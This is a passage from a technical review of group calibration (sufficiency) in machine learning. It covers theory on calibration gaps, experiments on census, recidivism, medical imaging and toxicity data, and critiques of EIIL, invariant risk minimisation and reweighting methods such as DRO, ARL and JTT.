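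The gap shrinks if the features partly reveal the group. Suppose the features sort people into two equal-sized types, 90% of the first type are in group 1, 90% of the second are in group 2, and the groups' rates are still 0.6 and 0.4. The best score is now 0.58 for the first type and 0.42 for the second, and the sufficiency gap falls to 0.036. With 99% in place of 90%, it falls to about 0.004. But the score is less accurate than before for the few members of group 2 whose features look like group 1's. With the 90% split, their score is 0.18 too high, compared with 0.1 when the features revealed nothing.

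Liu and colleagues also express this using information theory. The sufficiency gap of E[Y | X] is at most √(2 ln 2 × I), where I is the number of bits of information a person's group adds about the outcome once the features are known. In the example with rates of 0.6 and 0.4 and uninformative features, I is about 0.029 bits and the bound is 0.20, twice the actual gap.

A model without group labels therefore avoids this part of the gap only if the group adds nothing to the prediction once the features are known, or if the features identify the group. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* examines common patterns of difference between groups and finds that the first condition holds in only one of them, where the distribution of features differs between groups but the outcome rate for any given features is the same.

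The condition fails in a common situation, when a test has the same error rates in both groups but the disease is more common in one. Suppose a disease affects half of group 1 and a fifth of group 2, and a test comes back positive for 80% of sick people and 20% of healthy people in both groups. Among those who test positive, 80% of group 1 are sick but only 50% of group 2. If the groups are the same size and the test result is the only feature, the best score for a positive test is 0.68, which is 0.12 too low for group 1 and 0.18 too high for group 2.

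### How slowly the gaps can close

Where the features identify the group and the model is flexible enough, limited data is the only remaining cause of the gaps. Liu and colleagues show that even then the gaps can close much more slowly than the excess risk. They construct prediction problems in which ordinary training on n cases usually has an excess risk of the order of 1/n, while both gaps have a fixed chance of being at least of the order of 1/√n. Ignoring constant factors, 10,000 cases would give an excess risk of 0.0001 and a gap of 0.01.

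In their construction, each person is a point on a circle, and the outcome rate rises steadily in one direction, from 0.25 at one edge to 0.75 at the opposite edge. The model has to learn that direction from data. A random line through the centre divides the people into two groups.

With limited data, the model's direction will differ slightly from the true one. Two people who are mirror images across the model's direction get the same score, but the true direction is closer to one of them, so their true rates differ. The effect is clearest when the line between the groups runs along the model's direction, because the mirror images then always belong to different groups. If the model's direction is off by 0.1 radians, about six degrees, the sufficiency gap is 0.016. The excess risk is 0.0003, and its square root is 0.018, slightly more than the gap. This is why no proof could replace the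 square root in the theorem with something that shrinks faster.

On these problems, the limit applies to every method that learns a score of this form from features and outcomes alone, not only to ordinary training. For a single group with a share p of the population, the limit is of the order of 1/√(pn). With 10,000 training cases and a group that makes up 1% of them, that is 0.1, ten times the overall figure. The construction gives the small group its own circle and its own direction, so a model can learn that direction only from the group's 100 cases. Real groups usually have more in common, and a model can then learn about a small group partly from the larger one.

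### The Adult and Broward County experiments

Liu and colleagues tested the theory on two public datasets. Adult contains 14 features for each of 48,842 people, taken from US census records, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Broward contains 7 features for each of 7,214 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and the task is to predict whether they will reoffend within two years. It comes from the data ProPublica used in its investigation of COMPAS.

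The experiments used logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability. The model was trained on 80% of each dataset and tested on the rest. On Adult, the model first had all the features, including sex and race, and the calibration curves of men and women nearly coincided, as did those of the racial groups. When the group attribute was withheld, the curves moved apart only slightly, and the 95% bands around the groups' outcome rates still overlapped in all ten score bins.

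The same scores came close to sufficiency for other groups defined by age, education, type of employer, weekly working hours, and combinations such as race and sex. The bands overlapped in all or most bins. On Broward, the curves for sex, race and age also largely agreed, except in bins with too few people to estimate a rate.

Overlapping bands are a lenient test, so the experiments in which Liu and colleagues deliberately changed the excess risk are more informative. They trained on increasing amounts of data, averaging over 10 random training sets for Adult and 20 for Broward. On Adult, the sufficiency gap fell along with the loss, and for race it appeared to be heading to zero. When they simplified the model, by removing features or penalising large weights more heavily, the loss and the sufficiency gap rose together. These results fit the decomposition well, although they could observe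 only the loss and had to infer how the excess risk changed.

On Broward, the gap for race fell with more data, but the gap for sex stayed at about 0.03. That is probably sampling noise, since even a perfectly sufficient score would show an estimated gap of 0.02 to 0.03 on a test set of about 1,440 people split into eight score bins. The result is therefore not evidence that a real difference between men and women remained.

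Neither dataset is a hard test of missing group information. Adult records each person's relationship to others in the household, including "husband" and "wife", so withholding sex removes little information. Logistic regression with a few features has few weights to learn, so thousands of cases are plenty. Hansen and colleagues found a similar tendency across a wider range of models and groups in 2024. Liu and colleagues expect ordinary training to match the curves if the model family is rich enough, the training set is large enough, and the features roughly predict the group. They also prove that a score this close to the ideal will have unequal error rates when outcome rates differ between groups and outcomes are not perfectly predictable.

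### Features that leave out the group

Later work has examined models that fail one or more of those conditions. In 2025, *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* used newer US census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 and, separately, whether someone has public health insurance. It compared the calibration curves of racial and ethnic groups for models with and without group membership as an input.

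The models without group labels violated sufficiency in both tasks, though the miscalibration was small. For income, the violation affected only the category "Other". For health insurance, it affected nearly every group, and knowing the group improved predictions for nearly every group. This suggests that race and ethnicity carry information about insurance that the other features lack.

The "Other" category in the income task had a different problem. Adding race and ethnicity as an input did not make its calibration curve match the others, but fitting a separate model for each group did. The researchers suggest that the single model fitted this category poorly because the category had relatively few members.

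Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) give a more direct demonstration in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, which studies methods for removing demographic information from models. Their baseline was ordinary training without the group as an input, on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. To create a large difference in outcome rates between groups, they deleted half of the positive cases from the group that had fewer of them, or from the women in the X-ray data. The training and test data had the same altered rates, so the models could learn the rates they would be tested on.

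Randomly deleting positive cases from one group makes the outcome rarer in that group without changing what positive or negative cases look like. As in the example of the disease and the test, this should cause a gap unless the features reveal who belongs to which group. Parikh and colleagues measured this with a probe, a separate classifier that predicts a person's group from the model's internal representation of that person. They report the probe's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

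They also report the gap between the two groups' average errors, where a group's average error is its outcome rate minus its mean score.

| Task | AUROC of the probe for the group | Difference in average error |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, edema | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Chest X-rays, enlarged heart | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Adult | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| Dutch census | 0.77 | 0.22 |
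| COMPAS | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.63 | 0.08 |

In the three tasks where the probe almost always identified the group, the difference in average error was at most 0.02. In the other four it was between 0.08 and 0.23. Among those four, the difference was larger where the probe did better, the opposite of what one would expect from the probe's success alone. Presumably the groups' outcome rates also differed more in those datasets. The measure compares averages, so the curves can differ at some scores even when its value is small, but a difference of 0.2 is large.

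Parikh and colleagues then trained models to hide the group, which requires group labels in training. The difference in average error between the groups rose from 0.02 to 0.23 on Adult and from 0.01 to 0.10 for edema. Before this change, the models had been using indirect information about the group to give both groups accurate scores.

### Gaps that may be partly noise

Some recent reports of large gaps under ordinary training are based on very small groups. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained a small language model on 160,000 online comments to recognise toxic ones, and tested it on 20,000 others. The groups are defined by the identity a comment mentions, such as a religion or a sexual orientation, not by who wrote it. The model's ECE was 0.013 overall and 0.010 for comments that mentioned no identity, but for the eight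 identity groups it ranged from 0.039 for comments mentioning women to 0.144 for comments mentioning Jewish people.

The two groups had 566 and 83 comments, while 18,217 comments mentioned no identity. With the 15 bins Surana used, a perfectly calibrated group of 83 would show an ECE of about 0.13 if its scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1. Toxicity scores cluster near zero, where chance variation is smaller, so the ECE expected from chance alone is lower and some of the miscalibration is probably real.

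Surana reports that the 95% bootstrap intervals for the differences from comments that mention no identity all exclude zero. But Sadatsafavi and colleagues explain that the bootstrap pushes intervals like these upwards, and this seems to have happened in Surana's results. For comments mentioning Black people, the difference was 0.085, almost at the bottom of its interval of 0.077 to 0.180.

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) found that a model's calibration gap between African American patients and others depended heavily on which sample of eICU, a large database of intensive-care stays, was used. On the public subsample, calibration was far worse for African American patients. On the full sample, calibration was quite good and the gap was much smaller, although calibration was still worse for African American patients.

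They measured the calibration part of the loss by recalibrating the model on a group's own test data and recording how much the loss fell. Recalibrating and measuring on the same patients always lowers the loss a little, and lowers it most in small groups. Some of the disparity in the subsample may therefore be an artefact of its size.

### Skin-cancer detection

Medical imaging gives a different reason for caution, because many leading models come from contests that reward ranking cases correctly. Dominique and colleagues examined the winner of the 2020 skin-cancer contest, an ensemble of 18 neural networks with 90 sets of weights. The contest's leaderboard used AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores and would not change if every probability were halved.

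The winner ranked lesions very well on 10,982 test images, with an AUROC of 0.949 for melanoma. A single network that the researchers trained in the ordinary way reached 0.866.

The winner's probabilities were less reliable. In the calibration test, the statistic was 127.33 for overestimated risk and 8.45 for underestimated risk. The two are not strictly comparable, because each depends on how many images it covers, but overestimation was clearly the main problem. One likely cause is that the winning team added images from earlier contests to make up for the shortage of melanomas, which were only 2.4% of the test images. A model trained on a higher share of melanomas than appears in the images it is later used on tends to overestimate risk for everyone.

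An error shared equally by all groups does not separate their calibration curves, so the more relevant result is that age was the main demographic factor in the miscalibration. Melanoma also made up 3.4% of lesions from people aged 50 or over, compared with 1.3% of lesions from younger people. An image may not fully reveal a patient's age, in which case the missing information would separate the two age groups' curves.

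Dominique and colleagues found a small piece of evidence for this when they tested two of the ensemble's networks separately, one that received only the image and one that also received data such as the patient's age and sex. On the contest images, age was a leading factor in overestimation for the image-only network but not for the other. On a second dataset of 603 images from a New York cancer centre, however, age was the leading demographic factor for both. Skin tone did not emerge as a strong factor there, but that dataset has too few images of darker skin to tell whether it is one.

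The study is weaker evidence about ordinary training than it could have been, because the researchers did not run the calibration test on their own ordinarily trained network. They also do not report calibration error by age group, so the size of the gap is unknown. They cite the winner's 3,157 false positives, more than either runner-up had, as further support for overestimation. But they counted false positives at a cutoff chosen to catch 95% of melanomas, so the number depends on how the model ranks lesions, and a perfectly calibrated version with the same ranking would have just as many.

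### Models that learn from a few examples

The largest gaps come from a model whose weights were not trained on the task. In *Exposing and Mitigating Calibration Biases and Demographic Unfairness*, Shen, Szeto and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model that accepts images and text. Each prompt contained four example patients with the correct answers, followed by a new patient's image and a question such as whether it showed glaucoma. The probabilities the model gave to the possible answers served as its confidence.

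They used three datasets: 364 patients with photographs of the retina, 1,062 with skin lesions and 1,062 with chest X-rays. The model was right for 78%, 75% and 66% of the patients, and its overall ECE was 0.19, 0.24 and 0.28. They compared the ECE of men with that of women, and of patients under 60 with that of patients aged 60 or over.

| Dataset | Difference in ECE by sex | Difference in ECE by age |
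|---|---|---|
| Retina photographs | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Skin lesions | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.05 | 0.23 |

By a rough calculation from group sizes, the differences between the sexes are one to two standard errors, so they could be chance, and those between the age groups are more than four standard errors in every dataset. These figures concern the model's confidence in its answer and compare only the size of each group's errors, so they do not measure the distance between the groups' calibration curves. Still, two groups whose calibration errors differ by 0.2 or 0.3 are very unlikely to have matching curves.

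Missing group information cannot explain this result, because the prompts stated the patient's demographic attribute. The excess-risk theorem is also of little use here, since it guarantees small gaps only for a model close to the best possible predictor for the task. A general-purpose model given four examples is probably far from that, and its overall ECE of 0.19 to 0.28 means its confidence is badly off for patients as a whole.

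Shen and colleagues propose a correction that needs no further labelled cases. They ask the model the same question without an image, once in general terms and once for each demographic group. Without an image, the model should give every answer the same probability, so any departure from that shows how much its confidence favours one answer. They use these departures to rescale the model's confidence for real patients. The difference between the age groups fell to 0.10 for the retina photographs, 0.03 for the skin lesions and 0.02 for the chest X-rays. The method involves no training, but it requires each new patient's group at prediction time.

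## Can training on inferred worst-case groups match the curves?

When ordinary training leaves the groups' calibration curves apart, a developer without group labels can use an algorithm to look for the split of the training data across which an ordinary model's curves differ most, then train a new model to match its curves across that split. Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL), a 2021 method by Creager and colleagues, works this way. It raises accuracy on datasets altered to mislead ordinary training, but there is little evidence that it brings the curves of real demographic groups together. On the one dataset where the researchers checked, doing well on their main test is almost incompatible with matching curves.

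### Invariant risk minimisation

EIIL builds on invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a way of training models that will be used on data unlike their training data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) explains it with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so a model can do well in training by recognising grass, and then fail on a cow on a beach. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and 80% of cows stand on grass in one and 90% in the other. The link between grass and cows varies between the countries, while the link between an animal's shape and its species does not. Each country's photographs form an environment, a subset of the training data, and the model should behave alike across environments.

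The model first turns an input x into a representation Φ(x), which is a set of computed features, and a final classifier turns those into a prediction. IRM looks for a representation on which a single classifier is the best possible one in every environment at once. With squared or logistic loss, the best classifier outputs the outcome rate among cases that share a representation. One classifier can be best everywhere only if those rates agree, so the condition is

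E[Y | Φ(x), e] = E[Y | Φ(x), e′]

for every pair of environments e and e′, at every value of Φ(x) that occurs in both. If the representation is the score itself and the environments are demographic groups, this is sufficiency.

Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, make the link to calibration explicit. In their example, among patients given a score of 0.9 for an illness, 85% are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, which suggests that the model relies on something peculiar to each hospital. They also prove that the repair for a sufficient but miscalibrated score works across environments. If the outcome rate at each score is the same in all of them, one conversion calibrates the model everywhere.

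The exact condition is hard to enforce in training, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty. Training minimises the sum, over environments, of

average loss in e + λ × D(e)²

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. D(e) is the rate at which the loss in environment e changes when all of the model's log-odds are multiplied by a number slightly above 1. The log-odds of a score S are ln(S / (1 − S)). If the scores already suit the environment, no such rescaling reduces the loss, and D(e) is zero. For logistic loss with natural logarithms, D(e) is the average over the environment of

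(S − Y) × ln(S / (1 − S)).

Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with an imaginary conversation in which a student suggests using demographic groups as the environments. That would aim directly at sufficiency but require group labels in training.

### How EIIL finds its environments

EIIL infers two environments from the data, in three steps:

1. Train a reference model in the ordinary way and freeze it.
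2. Give each training case a probability of belonging to the first environment, starting from random values. Adjust these probabilities until the penalty for the reference model is as large as possible, then assign each case to an environment by a random draw.
3. Train a new model from scratch, with a penalty across the two environments.

The second step maximises |D(1)| + |D(2)|, with

D(e) = (1/N) Σ qᵢ(e) × (sᵢ − yᵢ) × ln(sᵢ / (1 − sᵢ)),

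where N is the number of training cases, sᵢ and yᵢ are the reference score and outcome of case i, and qᵢ(e) is its probability of belonging to environment e. There are as many probabilities to adjust as there are training cases. The split can depend on a person's outcome as well as their features, so an inferred environment need not be a recognisable kind of person.

Creager and colleagues also give a shortcut that needs no search. It sorts people into bins by reference score, then puts those who had the outcome in one environment and those who did not in the other. The outcome rate in each bin is then 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, the largest possible violation of the condition.

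Taken literally, this shortcut leads to an impossible task. If everyone in the first environment has the outcome and nobody in the second does, the outcome rates differ by 1 at every score that occurs in both, whatever model assigns the scores. A more useful split puts the reference model's correct predictions into one environment and its errors into the other. This split can violate the condition just as badly, and Creager and colleagues note that several splits tie for the maximum. When the reference model is so confident that only two bins contain cases, their shortcut amounts to splitting by errors.

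### The coloured digits

The standard test for these methods uses images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues gave the digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and the digits 5 to 9 the label 1, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so shape alone predicts the label at most 75% of the time. They also coloured the images so that, in training, red usually goes with label 1 and green with label 0. This pairing is wrong for 20% of images in one training environment and 10% in the other, but for 90% of the test images. A model trained in the ordinary way relies on colour, which is right for 85% of the training images, and then fails on the test.

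In this example, the reference model uses only colour and gives red images a score of 0.85 and green images 0.15. The table shows three ways of splitting its training data. The penalty is D(1)² + D(2)², as in IRM, where each D is an average over its own environment.

| Split of the training images | Share of red images with label 1 | Share of green images with label 1 | Difference in rates | Penalty |
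|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two supplied environments | 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.015 |
| Colour agrees or disagrees with the label | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 2.24 |
| Label is 1 or 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 |

Creager and colleagues calculated the differences of 0.1 and 1 in the first two rows. Liu and colleagues' sufficiency gap would be 0.05 and about 0.26 for those rows. By either measure, the supplied split gives only weak evidence that colour is unreliable, while the split by agreement makes colour useless. Shape matches the label 75% of the time in both halves of the split by agreement, so a model that relies on shape alone meets the condition.

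The penalty in the third row is zero even though the rates are as far apart as possible. Among images with label 1, the score is 0.15 too low for the 85% that are red and 0.85 too low for the 15% that are green. Their log-odds have opposite signs, so the products of error and log-odds cancel in the average. The penalty is therefore a poor measure of the distance between calibration curves. Creager and colleagues prove a close link between the two, but their proof squares the errors within each score bin before adding them up, which rules out this cancellation.

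*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that the IRM penalty can fail to enforce invariance and can produce a worse model than ordinary training. According to *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), a model with a penalty close to zero can still behave like an ordinarily trained one on data unlike its training data. Wald and colleagues prove that calibration in every environment removes misleading features from certain simple linear models, but only when there are more than twice as many environments as misleading features. Their result would need at least three environments for even one misleading feature, and EIIL infers two.

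The method works on the coloured digits. In Creager and colleagues' experiments, test accuracy was 13.8% with ordinary training, 65.5% with IRM using the supplied environments, and 68.4% with EIIL. A model given the images in grey, so that it could not use colour, reached 72.6%. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) later added EIIL to its own methods and also found that inferred environments could beat the supplied ones on this task.

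Arjovsky and colleagues plotted calibration curves for each environment, showing the share of images with label 1 against the model's output. The curves were closer together for IRM, which had been given the environments, than for ordinary training. The IRM curves still differed at the extremes, which the researchers attribute to the small number of images there.

### Adult-Confounded

The evidence on demographic groups comes from a dataset that Creager and colleagues call Adult-Confounded. They started from Adult, the census data that Liu and colleagues used, and defined four subgroups by sex and by whether a person is Black. In the original training data, the share earning more than $50,000 was 0.31 for non-Black men, 0.11 for non-Black women, 0.19 for Black men and 0.06 for Black women. They resampled people within each subgroup to make the share 0.94 for both subgroups of men and 0.06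 for both subgroups of women. In the test data, they reversed the two shares.

Predicting the outcome from sex alone would be correct for 94% of the training data and 6% of the test data. Race doesn't affect the outcome rate once sex is known, so the dataset mainly tests whether a model relies on sex, even though it has four subgroups.

Ordinary training was right for 31.1% of the test data. Adversarial reweighting, in which a second model learns to put more weight on cases that the first gets wrong, reached 61.3%, and EIIL reached 78.8%. In a separate run, the researchers removed parts of EIIL to see which ones mattered:

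| Version | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full EIIL | 68.7% | 79.8% |
| Inferred environments, no penalty | 78.6% | 69.2% |
| Penalty across two random environments | 94.7% | 17.6% |

The version without the penalty still gives each inferred environment equal weight, so each person in the smaller one counts for more. This weighting accounts for most of the improvement over ordinary training, and the penalty adds about ten points. A random split leaves the penalty no difference to reduce, because two random halves of the data have the same calibration curves.

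Creager and colleagues then plotted calibration curves on the training data. EIIL's curves were similar in the two inferred environments, which the penalty is designed to encourage. Its curves for the four demographic subgroups were noisy, but they were closer together than those from adversarial reweighting, which differed noticeably from one another. The researchers suggest that a better penalty might bring EIIL's subgroup curves closer.

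This is weak evidence that EIIL improves subgroup sufficiency. It consists of one plot for one altered dataset, using the same people the models were trained on, and Creager and colleagues do not quantify the gap. They compare EIIL with adversarial reweighting but not with ordinary training, the natural baseline for sufficiency.

The researchers also tuned each method using test data that a real project would lack. They tried 20 randomly chosen settings for each method and kept the one that did best on the reversed test data. They acknowledge that this makes every method look better than it would in practice, though they think the ranking still holds. Building that test set required records of sex and race, so group labels indirectly influenced the tuning even though EIIL's training used none.

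### A score that ignores sex cannot match these curves

The accuracy result is in tension with the sufficiency claim. A model does well on the reversed test by ignoring sex, but a score that ignores sex cannot be sufficient on the training data.

Suppose a model relies on one signal, such as a type of job, that 80% of high earners and 20% of everyone else have, among both men and women. Among training cases with the signal, about 98% of the men and 20% of the women are high earners. The model gives them all the same score, so the two calibration curves are 0.78 apart at that score. On the reversed data the gap is the same size, but the women's curve is higher.

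The same conflict arises for any score. Converting a sufficient score makes it calibrated within each group, so on the training data the converted scores must average 0.94 for men and 0.06 for women, matching the outcome rates. The score alone would then nearly reveal a person's sex.

A score whose curves coincide on the training data must also be right for at least 94% of that data after conversion. If a model predicts a high income whenever the converted score s is above one half, each prediction is right with probability s or 1 − s, whichever is larger. This probability is at least s for men and at least 1 − s for women. The average of s among men is 0.94, as is the average of 1 − s among women.

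EIIL classified 68.7% of people correctly. Its subgroup curves could have matched only if converting its scores would have raised that by 25 points, which seems very unlikely for a model that does so well once the rates are reversed. The version with random environments, which behaves much like ordinary training, exceeded 94%. Ordinary training probably matches the subgroup curves better than EIIL does on this training data. The excess-risk theorem would suggest this, because Adult's features largely reveal a person's sex.

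A score also can't be sufficient on both the training data and the reversed data unless it predicts perfectly or never gives a man and a woman the same value. For example, if 60% of the men and 60% of the women with a given score are high earners in the training data, reversing the rates divides the men's odds by (0.94/0.06)², about 245, and multiplies the women's odds by the same number. Then 0.6% of the men and 99.7% of the women with that score would be high earners.

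Creager and colleagues also found that EIIL's overall calibration curve on the reversed data was much closer to the diagonal than adversarial reweighting's, and they read this as a sign of sufficiency. But errors for men and women can cancel out in an overall curve.

The conflict arises because the inferred environments differ from the demographic groups. If the environments were men and women, the curve-matching penalty would push the model to use sex, or features that reveal it, since the 0.94 and 0.06 could not otherwise be reconciled. EIIL's worst split instead separates people whose income fits the pattern for their sex from those whose income does not, so the same penalty pushes the model to ignore sex.

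A model that ignores sex can have matching calibration curves for both sexes when the groups have equal outcome rates and the features relate to the outcome in the same way in each. A developer might reasonably want a model for such a population even if the training data come from a distorted one. But calibration curves on the training data cannot confirm that a future population will meet these conditions.

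EIIL also can't supply information that the features lack. In the earlier example where everyone has identical features and the groups' rates are 0.6 and 0.4, EIIL can split people only by outcome, which is a weak predictor of group membership.

### The reference model has to make the right mistake

EIIL can remove a model's reliance on a feature only if the reference model relied on it. Creager and colleagues showed this by varying the percentage of labels flipped at random in the coloured digits. With more than 20% flipped, colour predicts the label better than shape does, so the reference model learns colour, and EIIL matches or beats IRM trained on the supplied environments. With 10% to 20% flipped, EIIL does worse than IRM but better than ordinary training.

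When fewer than 10% of labels are flipped, the reference model learns shape. The worst split separates images where shape agrees with the label from images where it disagrees, so the new model learns to avoid shape, the feature it should use. EIIL therefore fails in this range, although ordinary training does well. When the researchers supplied a reference model that uses only colour, EIIL did well at every level of flipping, but building such a model requires knowing in advance which feature is misleading.

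A similar dependence appeared with photographs of birds, where most landbirds are shown against land and most waterbirds against water. The reference model worked best after a single pass through the training data, probably because it had by then learned the backgrounds and little else. With that reference model, EIIL's accuracy on waterbirds photographed against land was 78.7%, compared with 60.3% for ordinary training. For this result, EIIL's third step used group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) instead of the IRM penalty. GroupDRO minimises the loss of the environment with the highest loss and does not compare calibration curves.

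In the experiment on toxic comments, EIIL raised accuracy for the worst-off identity group from 61.6% to 67.0%, close to the 69.8% of a GroupDRO model trained with labels for whether a comment mentioned one of the identity groups. But the improvement came from balancing the two classes, not from finding hidden groups. Creager and colleagues let the tuning procedure choose the reference model, and it selected a constant classifier, which makes the same prediction for every comment. The errors of a constant classifier are all the comments of one class, so the two inferred environments were the toxic comments and the non-toxic ones. The researchers acknowledge this and note that the result is equivalent to GroupDRO with the class label as the environment.

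In his doctoral thesis, *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, Creager (2023) acknowledges that the method doesn't need environment labels but does need a reference model that fails in the way the developer wants to prevent. The thesis covers the digits, birds and comments datasets but omits Adult-Confounded, the only one of the four with calibration curves by demographic subgroup.

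### Replications and successors

In *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023) rebuilt Adult-Confounded with rates of 0.9 and 0.1 and reran EIIL. They tuned every method on a tenth of the training data, not the test data. They also added a test set in which half of every subgroup had high incomes.

EDNIL replaces the reference model with a network that has several output branches. Each branch learns a different relation between features and outcome, and each training case joins the environment of the branch that predicts it best. One extra loss term keeps the environments from being determined by the outcome alone, and another keeps the current model's loss similar across environments. The network keeps revising the environments while the main model trains.

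| Method | Accuracy with training rates | Accuracy with equal rates | Accuracy with reversed rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.4% | 66.8% | 40.7% |
| EIIL | 76.2% | 73.5% | 70.2% |
| EDNIL | 80.7% | 79.1% | 77.5% |
| EDNIL with environments set by the outcome alone | 91.8% | 66.7% | 41.3% |
| IRM with ideal environments supplied | 79.9% | 79.3% | 78.8% |

EIIL therefore still beats ordinary training on the reversed data without tuning on test data, though by less than in the original experiment. Splitting by the outcome alone gives almost the same result as ordinary training (fourth row), which confirms that it does not help.

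With rates of 0.9 and 0.1, a score whose curves coincide on data like the training set must be at least 90% accurate on that data after conversion. In the first column, ordinary training exceeds 90% but EIIL, EDNIL and IRM fall well short, so these three methods have probably moved the curves of men and women further apart in the population that produced the training data. Huang and colleagues report only accuracy, so the size of the gap is unknown.

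EIIL did less well on the harder tasks. On the bird photographs, it correctly classified 68.6% of waterbirds shown against land, compared with 72.8% for ordinary training, although the results varied a lot between runs. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, EIIL reached 51.7% accuracy on the examples that contradict a known shortcut, compared with 52.6% for ordinary training.

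Huang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but their explanation is plausible. Without test data, developers would pick the wrong reference model. On the bird data, training the reference model for 500 steps rather than 100 led to slightly higher validation accuracy (95.8% against 94.7%) but very different test accuracy.

*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) also uses inferred environments for tuning. It applies EIIL to held-out data, divides each of the two inferred environments by outcome, and chooses the settings that give the highest accuracy in the worst of the resulting environments. Only the final evaluation then needs group labels.

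The inferred environments only partly separate the real groups. Within an outcome class, the minority group's share differed between the two environments by 28.7 percentage points on average, where perfect separation would give 100. This partial separation was enough to pick models with good accuracy for the worst-off group, but Ghaznavi and colleagues evaluate their method by that accuracy, not by calibration.

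*Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) compared several versions of IRM on image datasets with supplied environments. The versions had similar accuracy in unfamiliar environments but differed in calibration error. IB-IRM, which also limits how much information the representation keeps, was the best calibrated on average. Because similar accuracy doesn't imply similar calibration here, a developer who wanted to use EIIL for sufficiency would have to choose both the penalty and the reference model by checking calibration curves for the real groups, which requires group labels.

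## Does giving more weight to hard examples match the curves?

In the Adult-Confounded experiment, most of EIIL's gain in accuracy came from giving some training cases more weight, and the penalty that compares curves added less. Several other methods use weighting alone. They assume that if the model serves a group badly, the group will show up as badly predicted cases, so giving those cases more weight protects the group without needing to know who is in it. This often raises accuracy for the worst-off group, but it also tends to push scores away from the true outcome rates. Cluster-Focal (2023), the only one of these methods designed to improve calibration, seems to work mostly because it uses a different loss function.

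### Protecting every group above a certain size

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a model to do well under the worst allowed reweighting of its training data. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, proposed it for services such as speech recognition, whose developers rarely know users' demographics. They worried that badly served users would leave, so the next round of training data would contain fewer people like them and the next model would serve that group even worse.

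The developer supplies only a lower limit on the size of the smallest group, say 20% of users. Every training case starts with a weight of 1, and DRO allows every reweighting that keeps the average weight at 1 and has an average squared change of at most (1/0.2 − 1)² = 16. Giving the members of a 20% group a weight of 5 and everyone else 0 is allowed, because the average squared change is only 0.2 × 4² + 0.8 × 1² = 4. The worst-case loss over the allowed reweightings is therefore at least as high as the loss of any group of at least 20%, and a model that keeps it low serves all such groups reasonably well. In practice, training ignores cases whose loss is below a threshold and penalizes the rest by the square of the excess.

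But the people who have the outcome can also form such a group. Suppose 20% of people have a disease and the recorded features don't help predict who they are. The calibrated score is 0.2 for everyone. The permitted reweightings include one with only sick people and one with only healthy people, so the score with the lowest worst-case logistic loss is 0.5. It would be 0.5 for any disease rate between about 6% and 94%. DRO doesn't distinguish people the model serves badly from people whose outcomes nobody could have predicted.

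Hashimoto and colleagues recognised part of this problem. They note that the worst case can consist entirely of misclassified examples, and they call their approach unsuitable for classifiers used in lending, criminal justice or admissions, because the minorities it protects may not be the demographic groups that have suffered discrimination. In their main test, 1,000 online workers used an autocomplete system to copy out tweets. Among those given tweets in African-American English, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share willing to keep using the system from 0.7 to 0.85, but neither figure measures calibration.

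### A second model that sets the weights

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) argued in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* that DRO risks concentrating on outliers, such as mislabelled cases. Their method, ARL, protects only groups that a simple model can recognise from people's features and outcomes. It alternates between training the main model to minimise a weighted loss and training a second model, usually a linear one, to set the weights that maximise that loss. Each person's weight is 1 plus the ratio of the second model's output for that person to its average output, so nobody's weight falls to zero.

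On Adult, the lowest AUROC of any demographic group rose from 0.867 with ordinary training to 0.881 with ARL. On COMPAS, it fell from 0.674 to 0.658. Lahoti and colleagues suggest that the groups in COMPAS are harder to recognise, since a linear model inferred race with an accuracy of only 0.61, compared with 0.90 on Adult. They tuned every method by its overall AUROC, so they needed group labels only for evaluation.

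AUROC doesn't measure how the weights change the predicted probabilities. On Adult, the weights clustered around 1 and 4, and the high weights went to misclassified people and to high earners whom the model had classified correctly. If every high earner has a weight of 4 and everyone else has a weight of 1, a set of people 20% of whom are high earners has a weighted rate of (4 × 0.2) / (4 × 0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5, and a flexible model will score them 0.5.

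### Training twice

*Just Train Twice* (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) replaces the second model's changing weights with fixed ones. It first trains an ordinary model for a limited number of steps and collects the training cases that model gets wrong, called the error set. It then trains a final model from scratch, counting each case in the error set several times. Stopping the first model early matters because a model trained for too long may fit every case and leave the error set empty.

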